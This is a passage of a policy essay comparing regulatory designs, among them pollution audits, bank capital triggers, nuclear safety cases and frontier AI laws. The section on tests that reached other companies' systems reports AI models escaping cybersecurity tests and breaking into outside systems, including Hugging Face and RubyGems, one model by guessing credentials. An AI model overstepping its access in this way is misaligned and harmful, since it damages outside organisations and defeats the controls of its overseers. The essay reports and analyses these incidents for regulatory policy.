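Despite this reduction, there is little evidence that many more plants obeyed the law. In the later survey, the share of readings within the limit was 2.9 percentage points higher under the reform, a difference that could easily be chance. The change was clearer among extreme polluters, since the share of readings below ten times the limit rose by 1.7 percentage points from 97.5%. This pattern makes sense if the board punished only the worst cases. A plant risked little from a truthful report of slightly excessive pollution, but could be closed if the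 report showed enormous pollution.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show which change made auditors honest. Random assignment and central payment remove auditors' reason to please the client, while repeat measurements make lying risky. The International Growth Centre, which funded research on the scheme, reports in *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* that the board adopted a similar package in January 2015.

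Who inspectors answer to can matter more than how much discretion they have. The auditors had much less room for judgement than bank examiners do. They took samples and compared a number with a limit, which is about as close to applying a rule as an inspection can get, yet they still reported false results. More precise limits would not have helped. The board's officials, by contrast, chose their inspections with hardly any formal constraint and did better than chance.

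The effects of discretion also depend on which decision the inspector is making. Choosing where to inspect draws on scattered local knowledge, and a mistaken visit wastes only an inspector's time. Rating a bank has immediate consequences for the bank and its town, which puts pressure on the inspector to be lenient. A regulator could therefore give officials wide discretion over where to inspect and much less over how to act on what they find.

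### From common failures to rare ones

Gujarat's pollution board monitored many plants, and pollution above the limit was common. Officials who chose badly could learn from the next round of readings. A nuclear regulator almost never sees the accident it is trying to prevent, so its inspectors have fewer chances to learn which warning signs matter.

Weak signs of danger can still help regulators decide where to inspect. Suppose one of 100 reactors has a dangerous hidden fault, and the regulator can thoroughly inspect 20. Choosing at random gives a 20% chance of finding it. Officials who choose the 20 themselves do better if their selection has more than a 20% chance of including the faulty reactor. Knowledge only slightly better than guesswork is enough, as it was in Gujarat. But at Davis-Besse, the faulty reactor's good reputation led inspectors to focus elsewhere, which made their choices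 worse than random ones.

Reserving a few inspections for random selection gives only modest protection against this. If officials choose 15 reactors and draw five at random from the other 85, they have a 6% chance of catching an unsuspected fault in one of those 85. When a single fault could be catastrophic, inspecting every reactor, as the French did with their vessel lids, is much safer. Gujarat's board could not inspect everyone often, but a regulator with a few dozen firms may be able to, and it would then gain much less from choosing well which firms to inspect.

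The banks in the rotation were small too. In 1996, average assets were $95 million at those supervised by the FDIC and $160 million at those supervised by the Federal Reserve. The sample also left out any bank whose last rating was worse than 2. Researchers can compare failures with earlier ratings among small banks because enough of them fail, but they cannot do this for the few giant banks whose collapse could damage a whole economy.

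Federal examiners who were strict with small banks were not necessarily strict with the largest ones. CSBS complained that regulators had never taken formal enforcement action against the largest banks that taxpayers rescued in 2008. It cited the minutes of an FDIC board meeting that November, when Citigroup was close to running out of cash. Citigroup's liquidity rating was no worse than 3, and the head of the OCC explained that the rating already took into account the rescue the board was about to approve. If unemployment in one state makes examiners more lenient, the possible collapse of a national bank probably has a larger effect. The rotation study gives reason to expect leniency when strictness would do harm, but it cannot show how large the effect would be at that scale.

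Any government with enough qualified auditors can copy the audit reform's random assignment and payment from a common fund, but repeating the measurements is harder. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney and expose a false reading within days. No quick second measurement can show whether an auditor underestimated the chance of a reactor accident, and outside auditors of AI companies face the same difficulty with rare, severe failures. Another auditor could examine the same evidence independently, but if the two disagreed, someone would still have to judge which was right.

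## Designs that join fixed triggers to judgement

A legislature can fix in advance what must happen when a warning sign appears and still leave much of the rest to officials' judgement. American bank law bases this approach on a falling capital ratio, British nuclear licensing on the operator's own safety case, and the international bank rules on a published measure of credit growth. Regulators have used all three for years, so there is a record of where each one fails.

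### How waiting raised the savings-and-loan bill

Savings-and-loan associations (S&Ls) were American lenders that took in savings and made long home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay savers more than they earned on their old mortgages. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 S&Ls, with $220 billion of assets, were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund that insured their deposits held only $6.3 billion.

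The S&Ls' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, let them stay open. It cut the capital it required from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982, and it relaxed the accounting rules so that more S&Ls would meet the requirement. An S&L that sold a mortgage at a loss because interest rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and count the part not yet recorded as if it were an asset. If it sold a $100,000 mortgage for $80,000, it could report a loss of $2,000 in the first year and an asset of $18,000.

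Keeping an insolvent lender open is dangerous because its owners have nothing left to lose. Suppose an S&L has assets of 95 and deposits of 100. If it does nothing risky, the insurance fund loses 5 and the owners get nothing. Now suppose it makes a bet that gains 20 one time in four and loses 20 otherwise. The bet is a bad one, but the owners keep 15 if it succeeds, so it is worth 3.75 to them. The insurance fund's expected loss rises from 5 to

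0.75 × 25 = 18.75.

Congress and several states had also just given S&Ls broad new powers, including the power to lend builders the full appraised value of a project. The industry's assets grew by 56% between 1982 and 1985. Empire Savings, in Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years, and failed in 1984.

By then the Bank Board's own accounting was hindering enforcement, because the board based its actions on the capital that S&Ls reported. At the end of 1984, only 71 S&Ls, with $14.8 billion of assets, were insolvent by the board's measure, but 695, with $360 billion, were insolvent when goodwill and other intangible assets were excluded. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion.

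Waiting caused only part of the increase, since the new powers and a collapse in Texas property would have caused losses anyway. The belief behind the policy was also partly right, as interest rates fell in 1983 and many S&Ls returned to profit. The FDIC also let some weak savings banks stay open in those years, but it controlled them more tightly and lost far less. Letting insolvent firms grow probably did the most damage.

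The Bank Board had little room to act differently. It lacked the money to close the insolvent firms, the Reagan administration opposed spending any, and S&L owners had allies in Congress. Until 1984 the Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers.

### Prompt corrective action

In 1991 Congress passed a law meant to make this kind of forbearance much harder. Under prompt corrective action, regulators must sort banks into bands by their capital, and certain steps become compulsory as a bank drops from one band to the next. The table combines the thresholds in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) with the requirements in the U.S. Code's *Title 12*, leaving out one further capital test:

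| Band | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Or below 4% | A recovery plan, generally within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions, new branches and new business |
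| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Or below 3% | The regulator must also take at least one step from a list |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity at or below 2% of assets | Closure, generally within 90 days |

The list in the fourth row includes making the bank sell new shares, shrink, give up a risky activity, or dismiss its directors. Regulators choose among these measures, so the law determines when they must act but leaves much of the method to them. They can also treat a bank as weaker than its capital suggests if, after offering it a hearing, they find its practices unsafe.

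The law had its first severe test after 2007. GAO counted 569 banks that fell into the bottom three bands between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and only 30 had recovered.

All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of assets, even though a bank that closes with equity worth 2% of its assets should be able to repay everyone. Some of that loss reflects further losses before closure and the low prices that buyers pay in a slump, but the rest arose because the banks' books had badly overstated the value of their loans. Another 25 banks failed without ever entering the bottom bands, and their median loss was 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before they failed, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower under prompt corrective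 action, a difference that could be due to chance.

This comparison probably understates what the law achieves, because it covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay well clear of the bands, and the figures leave out banks that survive because of it. *Fixing prompt corrective action*, a journal article, reports that forensic studies of the crisis found a higher average loss rate than before the law, but the two periods had different crises, so the law may not have caused the increase.

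Regulators also valued the law for benefits that loss rates do not measure well. It helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. The 90-day limit gave potential buyers time to examine a failing bank's loans, which FDIC staff thought led to higher bids.

### Signals that come before capital

Capital falls late because a bank has to admit a loss before the loss reduces its capital. In 1991, GAO's *Bank Supervision* had already described capital as a lagging indicator, and found that regulators should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases it reviewed. GAO wanted "tripwires" that would force regulators to act on the underlying problems. Congress told regulators to set standards for matters such as management and loan quality, but let them decide whether to act when a bank fell short, and they seldom used that power.

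Other figures would have given more warning. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed and 1.0% at comparable healthy banks. Commercial property accounted for 59% of loans at the banks that failed and 39% at the others. GAO built a statistical model from indicators that researchers had identified in the 1990s, so it did not choose them with hindsight. Using data from early 2008, the model put the chance of failing within a year at 20% for banks that would fail without entering the bottom bands, and at 3% for healthy banks.

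Supervisors had also put more than four-fifths of the 252 failed banks in one part of GAO's review on a watch list, typically 631 days before they failed. In many cases they took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the failure. As at Silicon Valley Bank, nothing required them to act on what they knew.

The main objection to earlier triggers is that they also catch healthy banks. Suppose 30 of 1,000 banks will fail, and a trigger catches 24 of them but also 10% of the rest, which is 97 banks. Only 24 of the 121 banks it catches, about one in five, will fail. Closing all 121 would be absurd, but stopping them from growing for six months while examiners read their loan files might be well worth it. An early, unreliable signal can reasonably trigger mild measures, and the law could reserve drastic ones for a later, more reliable signal.

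Banks would also adapt to a new trigger. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes a ratio based on nonperforming assets, broadly loans on which borrowers have stopped paying. In the 1980s, an S&L might lend $1.28 million to a builder who wanted $1 million for two years, with the extra $280,000 covering the S&L's fee and all the interest. The builder could not miss an interest payment, so a trigger based on missed payments would not have gone off until the loan fell due.

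In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers. The regulators did so but added none, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). Silicon Valley Bank then failed with large bond losses that its capital ratios did not include, and Signature Bank failed two days later. GAO found that new FDIC guidance would have required examiners to consider stronger action against Signature as early as 2019, but not to take it. FDIC officials said they meant to replace "consider" with "require". The limits on bank examiners that took effect in November 2026 work against that aim.

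### Safety cases in British nuclear regulation

Under British nuclear law, an operator may not do anything that could affect nuclear safety without an adequate safety case, an argument that must show, among other things, that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tests this argument. Most site licence conditions set goals and leave the operator to work out how to meet them, according to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*.

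*Safety cases*, ONR's guide for inspectors, describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. One of its sample claims is that the fuel will contain its radioactive material in normal operation and in the faults the operator should expect. In an illustration with invented numbers, the metal tubes around the fuel stay intact below 900°C, and the worst expected fault, a cooling pump failing at full power, heats them to 780°C, give or take 50 degrees. The argument would be that even 830°C is safely below 900°C. The evidence would be furnace tests on the tubes, the calculation of the fault, and experiments showing that the computer program behind the calculation can be trusted.

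Suppose one pump is already out for repair when another fails. The tubes reach 880°C, or possibly 930°C, and the safety argument no longer holds. The operator therefore adopts a rule to cut power to 70% whenever a pump is out. The rule is as precise as a speed limit, and an inspector can check compliance against the control-room log. But it comes from an analysis of this particular reactor by the people who run it.

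The operator must also ask whether it could reasonably do more, such as install a spare pump. Inspectors look for weak points. They ask whether the tubes in the furnace tests were new or had spent years in a reactor, and why a pump failure is the worst fault to expect. The last question is the hardest, and American reviewers got it wrong before Three Mile Island.

Operators' duty to make the safety argument comes mainly from three licence conditions. Condition 14 covers how operators produce safety cases, condition 15 requires them to review the cases periodically, normally at least every ten years, and condition 23 requires an adequate case and the operating limits derived from it. ONR can also set hold points, which are stages, such as the start of construction or the first loading of fuel, that the operator may not pass without ONR's agreement.

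Hunterston B, an ageing plant in Scotland, shows how this works when a reactor's condition is in doubt. Its reactor cores were built from graphite bricks, which crack with age. Reactor 3, shut since March 2018, stayed shut while ONR assessed whether the owner's new safety case justified a restart. ONR let Reactor 4 restart in August 2019, but only until its core had produced 16.025 terawatt-days of energy, which would bring it to about the same state as Reactor 3. ONR treated not knowing enough about the core as a reason in itself to keep the reactor off, whereas American officials had felt unable to close Davis-Besse without proof of danger.

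### Nimrod and the paperwork problem

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that its author wants a particular answer. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that people writing safety cases like this one set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have looked for what might make it unsafe. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices and give the reports a "thud factor". Crews at the Nimrod's base did not know its safety case existed, and anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use a single computer terminal at the manufacturer's offices.

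Haddon-Cave also drew on an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, which lists traps for people who write safety cases. Kelly thought the worst trap was treating the document as the goal. He warned that many organisations have people who can write a safety case but nobody who can challenge it.

ONR reprints both lists in its guide, and much of the guide responds to them. Operators must involve the people who will use a safety case in writing it, and must identify its weaknesses themselves. They must also disclose any significant use of AI in drafting it, which matters more as long documents become easier to produce. Unlike a British reactor's safety case, Nimrod's did not need an outside regulator's acceptance before the aircraft flew. Nimrod is therefore better evidence against safety cases without independent testing than against safety cases in general.

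The complaint about paperwork persists, though. The British taskforce on nuclear regulation called for a "fundamental reset" of how operators develop safety cases. In June 2026 the regulator, ONR, replaced two older guides with the present one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that the regulator wants safety cases to become practical documents again, instead of something operators produce mainly to satisfy it. It is too early to tell whether they will. Even under the new guidance, an operator who expects a searching review has a good reason to include everything.

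Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a safety case, which defends a conclusion, is no substitute for a systematic search for what could go wrong. British nuclear practice partly meets this objection because ONR expects the safety case to include a comprehensive analysis of faults. An industry that copied the format of safety cases without decades of fault analysis behind it would benefit much less from them.

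### The countercyclical capital buffer

Bank failures tend to follow years of rapid lending, when losses are low and more capital seems unnecessary. The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra requirement that national authorities can raise in a boom and release in a slump, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The Basel Committee designed it in 2010, and European countries have used it since 2014.

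The committee published a formula as a starting point. It takes the credit owed by a country's households and companies as a percentage of GDP, and subtracts the long-run trend of that percentage. The result is the credit gap. If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the suggested buffer is zero. If it is above 10, the buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In between, as Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, set out, the buffer is

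0.3125 × gap − 0.625.

A gap of 6 points therefore gives 1.25%, and a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets in that country would need another €1.25 billion of capital.

Officials do not have to follow the formula. They start from the credit gap, look at other evidence and then decide, an approach the committee calls "guided discretion". In the European Union, they must publish the formula's rate beside their own every quarter and justify their choice. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, reported in *A Review of Macroprudential Policy in the EU in 2017* (2018) that many countries had chosen a different rate from the formula's.

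Later research goes further and finds that the formula hardly influences officials' decisions. Döme and Sigmund studied the decisions of European authorities from late 2014 to 2023 and found that neither the credit gap nor the other indicators the board recommends explained them. Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, agree about the credit gap but think officials responded systematically to house prices and bad loans. Döme and Sigmund point out that this result leaves out countries that had never used the buffer.

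Ignoring the formula may have been reasonable. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single warning sign across many countries and past crises, but says officials should treat it as guidance rather than a binding rule. The gap can also mislead for years after a boom. Suppose credit climbs from 100% of GDP to 160%, then falls back to 140%, and the boom has pulled the trend up to 155%. The gap is then −15 percentage points. If the trend stayed at that level, credit could grow by another 17% of GDP before the formula produced a buffer above zero. Many countries had negative gaps between 2015 and 2019.

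As a result, few of them had much of a buffer to release when the pandemic struck, a shock that had nothing to do with credit. Most of those that had one released it, which Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) describe as the first wide use of the buffer in a downturn. Many authorities have since used their discretion to depart from the complicated credit-gap formula and adopt a simpler rule, a positive rate in normal times whatever the credit gap. Döme and Sigmund found that this choice explained buffer rates better than anything else they tested.

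The strongest evidence for the formula is a calculation of what it would have done before 2008. Döme and Sigmund estimate that European banks would have built up about €289 billion of extra capital, more than the roughly €240 billion that EU governments spent supporting financial institutions. This is encouraging, but the capital would not always have been in the banks that needed it, and the committee designed the formula after seeing the crisis. The estimate also assumes that every authority would have followed the formula at the height of a boom, although Döme and Sigmund's own study suggests that few would have.

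### What happens while officials hesitate

The following comparison is a judgement from the evidence above, not a measurement:

| | Prompt corrective action | Safety case | Countercyclical buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast once capital falls, but capital falls late | Slow, since a review can take many months | Slow to build up, quick to release |
| Resistance to pressure | Strong for ordinary banks, doubtful for giant ones | Good if the regulator is willing to refuse | Weak, since officials can stay at zero and explain why |
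| Resistance to gaming | Weak, because banks value their own loans | Mixed: there is no fixed line to stop short of, but the operator writes the case | Strong for any one bank, though lending can move outside banks |
| Expert staff | Few to read the ratio, many to check the loans behind it | Many, in the firm and the regulator | A small team of economists |

The entry on giant banks reflects the problem of time inconsistency, since few people would believe that a 90-day limit would be enforced if closing the bank would cause others to fail. Some officials told GAO that a large bank short of capital is more likely than a small one to get help or extra time.

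The three arrangements also differ in what happens if officials fail to decide. An undercapitalised American bank may not expand until its regulator has accepted a recovery plan, and if it submits no acceptable plan, it faces the same rules as a bank in the next band down. Hunterston's Reactor 3 stayed off while ONR decided. In both cases, delay costs the firm money, which gives it a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly. With the buffer as first designed, the rate stayed at zero if the authority could not agree, so delay benefited the banks. A positive rate in normal times partly reverses this.

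When the firm bears the consequences of delay, a regulator can be slow or over-cautious without suffering for it. American bank law addresses this by generally giving regulators 60 days to answer a bank's recovery plan. That is reasonable for a plan about capital, but a short limit on reviewing a reactor safety case could force officials to either reject a sound argument or accept one they had not finished checking.

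A default, whether it allows an activity or stops it, works best when it depends on a fact that is hard to dispute, such as whether a document has arrived. Officials can then judge whether the document is any good. TEPCO could repeatedly postpone its earthquake review because its reactors kept running in the meantime.

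## Rules for frontier AI written in advance

The main laws on frontier AI base who has duties, and when, on facts that are hard to dispute, such as how much computation went into a model or how many days have passed since an incident. They leave most of what those duties require to judgement, and the developer usually makes that judgement first.

### What the laws fix and what they leave open

The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Every developer must document its models, but the stricter duties cover only models with "systemic risk", roughly a danger on the scale of a whole society. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The duties above that threshold include incident reporting and adversarial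 testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*). A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer may argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission may apply the stricter duties to a smaller model that it considers equally capable.

Most of these duties are principles. A developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, keep its cybersecurity "adequate" and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice makes some of these duties more precise. It names four dangers that every signatory must study: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. It also sets deadlines in days. Each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and which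 safeguards are enough. Meta chose not to sign the Code in 2025. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they obey the Act.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
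| Yearly revenue for the full duties | No minimum | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
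| What the developer judges | Which risks to accept and how to reduce them | The same | The same |
| What officials judge | Whether the assessment and safeguards are good enough | Whether the developer followed its own framework and told the truth | Much the same as in California |

A company with annual sales of $40 billion could be fined $1.2 billion in the EU. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 13 minutes of that company's sales.

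SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk numerically, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. But the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer has to decide whether it is.

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain why it is hard to turn more of these duties into rules. An AI model can respond differently each time to the same input, so two laboratories can run the same test properly and get different results. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards if a model succeeds in more than 5% of its attempts at a simulated cyberattack. One laboratory counts 3 successes in 100 attempts and another counts 7, which could easily happen by chance. To work as a rule, the promise would also have to specify the number of attempts and how much variation to allow.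 Bisconti and Galisai want technical standards to set these details, with different limits for different uses.

### Training computation as a trigger

A developer can estimate training computation before it starts. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about

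6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the European line and well below the Californian one. California also counts later retraining, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese business site. If the developer uses another 9 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, the total reaches 1.08 × 10²⁶, which is above California's line too.

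The trouble with a fixed number is that developers keep learning to do more with less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take

10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

after t years. The result drops below 10²⁵ once 6ᵗ exceeds 10, which takes 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. After two years it is 2.8 × 10²⁴. The tenfold gap between the two thresholds sounds large, but at this rate it is worth only about 15 months of progress.

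The rate is uncertain. If efficiency only triples each year, the same drop takes 25 months. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one invented example, a method cuts the computation needed by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 at 10²⁰. A small developer's efficiency may therefore improve more slowly than the average rate.

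Anthropic's figures suggest that California's threshold is already too high to catch every leading model. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that the very strongest models could still have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

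This matters because SB 53 attaches some duties to the company and others to the model. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the law's compute threshold, it counts as a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. But the framework and the report that must accompany a new release only have to cover models above that threshold. SB 53 would require neither for a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, though such a model could be among the best in the world and would be well above the EU's threshold.

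Lowering California's threshold would fix this for a while, but it would also cover more ordinary companies. As computing gets cheaper, more of them can afford to train a model above any given threshold. That is a reason to raise the threshold, while efficiency is a reason to lower it, so no single number can mark both the dangerous models and the most advanced ones. The Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. In California, a state department must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

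A developer can also stay under the training-compute threshold by letting a smaller model compute for longer each time it answers a question, since that computation does not count as training. Banks did something similar when they rearranged loans to reduce the capital they had to hold.

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are only meant as a cheap first filter. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires skilled people and a finished model, while anyone with the hardware records can check how much computation was used to train it. Suppose 500 companies train general-purpose models and a thorough evaluation costs $2 million. Evaluating every company's best model would cost $1 billion. If a threshold exempted all but 15 companies, the evaluations would cost $30 million.

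That defence is convincing only if something else catches the dangerous models the filter misses. In the EU, the Commission can do this by designating a model below the threshold. California's attorney general has no similar power, so coverage there depends on the threshold alone.

One alternative is to measure what training achieved. A language model learns to predict the next token, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 8 has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08, and one that manages 1 in 6 has a loss of 1.79. A model trained with a more efficient algorithm would reach 1.79 with less computation, but a limit set at 1.79 would still apply to it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits that they would not pass until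 they could monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate and quotes an employee of the AI evaluator METR who thinks it much better than computation alone.

Kaplan is more doubtful about using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which is where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. If a law set a limit on loss, a developer could stop just short of it and put the rest of its effort into reinforcement learning. Regulators would also need to measure loss on a fixed set of text and keep that text out of the training data.

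### Tests that reached other companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies after guessing credentials it took to be part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

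The European Commission considers the AI Act's definitions broad enough to cover AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. People disagree, however, about when the Act starts to apply. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as excluding planning, pre-training and all later training up to the first deployment, even if that deployment is only inside the company.

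The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for a planned, temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, so it is unclear whether the phrase also covers a laboratory test that gets out by accident.

The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares that developers must manage systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The two positions conflict most over a model that the company never sells. They are easier to reconcile if the model later goes on sale, since officials can then ask how the company managed its risks during training. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts do not agree on how its powers apply before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues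 that a model may fall under the Act even if the company never releases it to the public.

If the narrow reading is right, a developer has fewer duties for a dangerous model that it keeps for experiments than for a safer one that it sells. That makes much less sense for a model that can reach the internet than for most products, which cannot harm the public while they stay in a laboratory.

Reporting rules have the same weakness. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which it did, but that the rules may not require a report of the next such incident.

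California's SB 53 reaches further inside the company in one respect, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the law defines reportable incidents quite narrowly. Most of the categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if it fitted this last category. The people who wrote the definition apparently did not expect a model under test to carry out a serious break-in without causing physical harm.

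Illinois has made regulation start earlier by including development among the regulated activities, according to 虎嗅网, but the main disclosure duties in state laws still begin at deployment.

### What the Commission has done since August

Developers had duties under the Act for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that other parts of the Act will keep taking effect until 2030. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened before August 2, which may give the company another argument against a fine.

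The Commission first used its new powers in late August. It asked more than 30 developers how they secure their models, monitor them after release and let outsiders test them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked about copyright.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, found them insufficient and made formal requests. Constantin (2026) reports this in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In early December a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI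 and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission may have an easier case over an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never submitted the report the Act required. Officials would mainly have to show that the incident was reportable and that no report arrived, whereas proving a risk assessment inadequate means arguing about what a careful developer would have foreseen. OpenAI could still answer that the research exemption covered the test.

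Four months between gaining new powers and a possible investigation is not slow for a bank or nuclear regulator. It is harder to tell whether the available penalties would prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that if the Commission restricts a model, the developer can say it has already shut that model down and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to spell out the safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. After several similar incidents, regulators may know enough about this hazard to write a precise rule.

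The AI Office also needs people who can judge a developer's evidence. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the office's legal powers are sufficient but wants it to have more money, expertise and political support. Outside evaluators could do some of the work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop the office held on how qualified and independent they should be. The experience of Gujarat's pollution auditors suggests that who chooses and pays the evaluators will matter a great deal.

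### A framework that its author can rewrite

California requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. In effect, the company writes its own rule, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks it or makes misleading statements about it. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

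The company can therefore change the framework, act on the change and explain it up to a month later. Suppose a framework forbids the release of a model that would earn $500 million. Breaking the framework might cost $1 million per violation, while rewriting it would cause only embarrassment. A company tempted to release the model would have no reason to break the framework when it could rewrite it.

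This is the problem of time inconsistency again, except that the company both makes the promise and decides whether to keep it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, and dropped an earlier commitment to hold back more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so its best-known promises were in a document it regarded as voluntary.

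Giving frameworks legal force may also make them vaguer. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the accusation had no legal effect of its own. But a company's lawyers could easily conclude from it that any precise promise creates legal risk.

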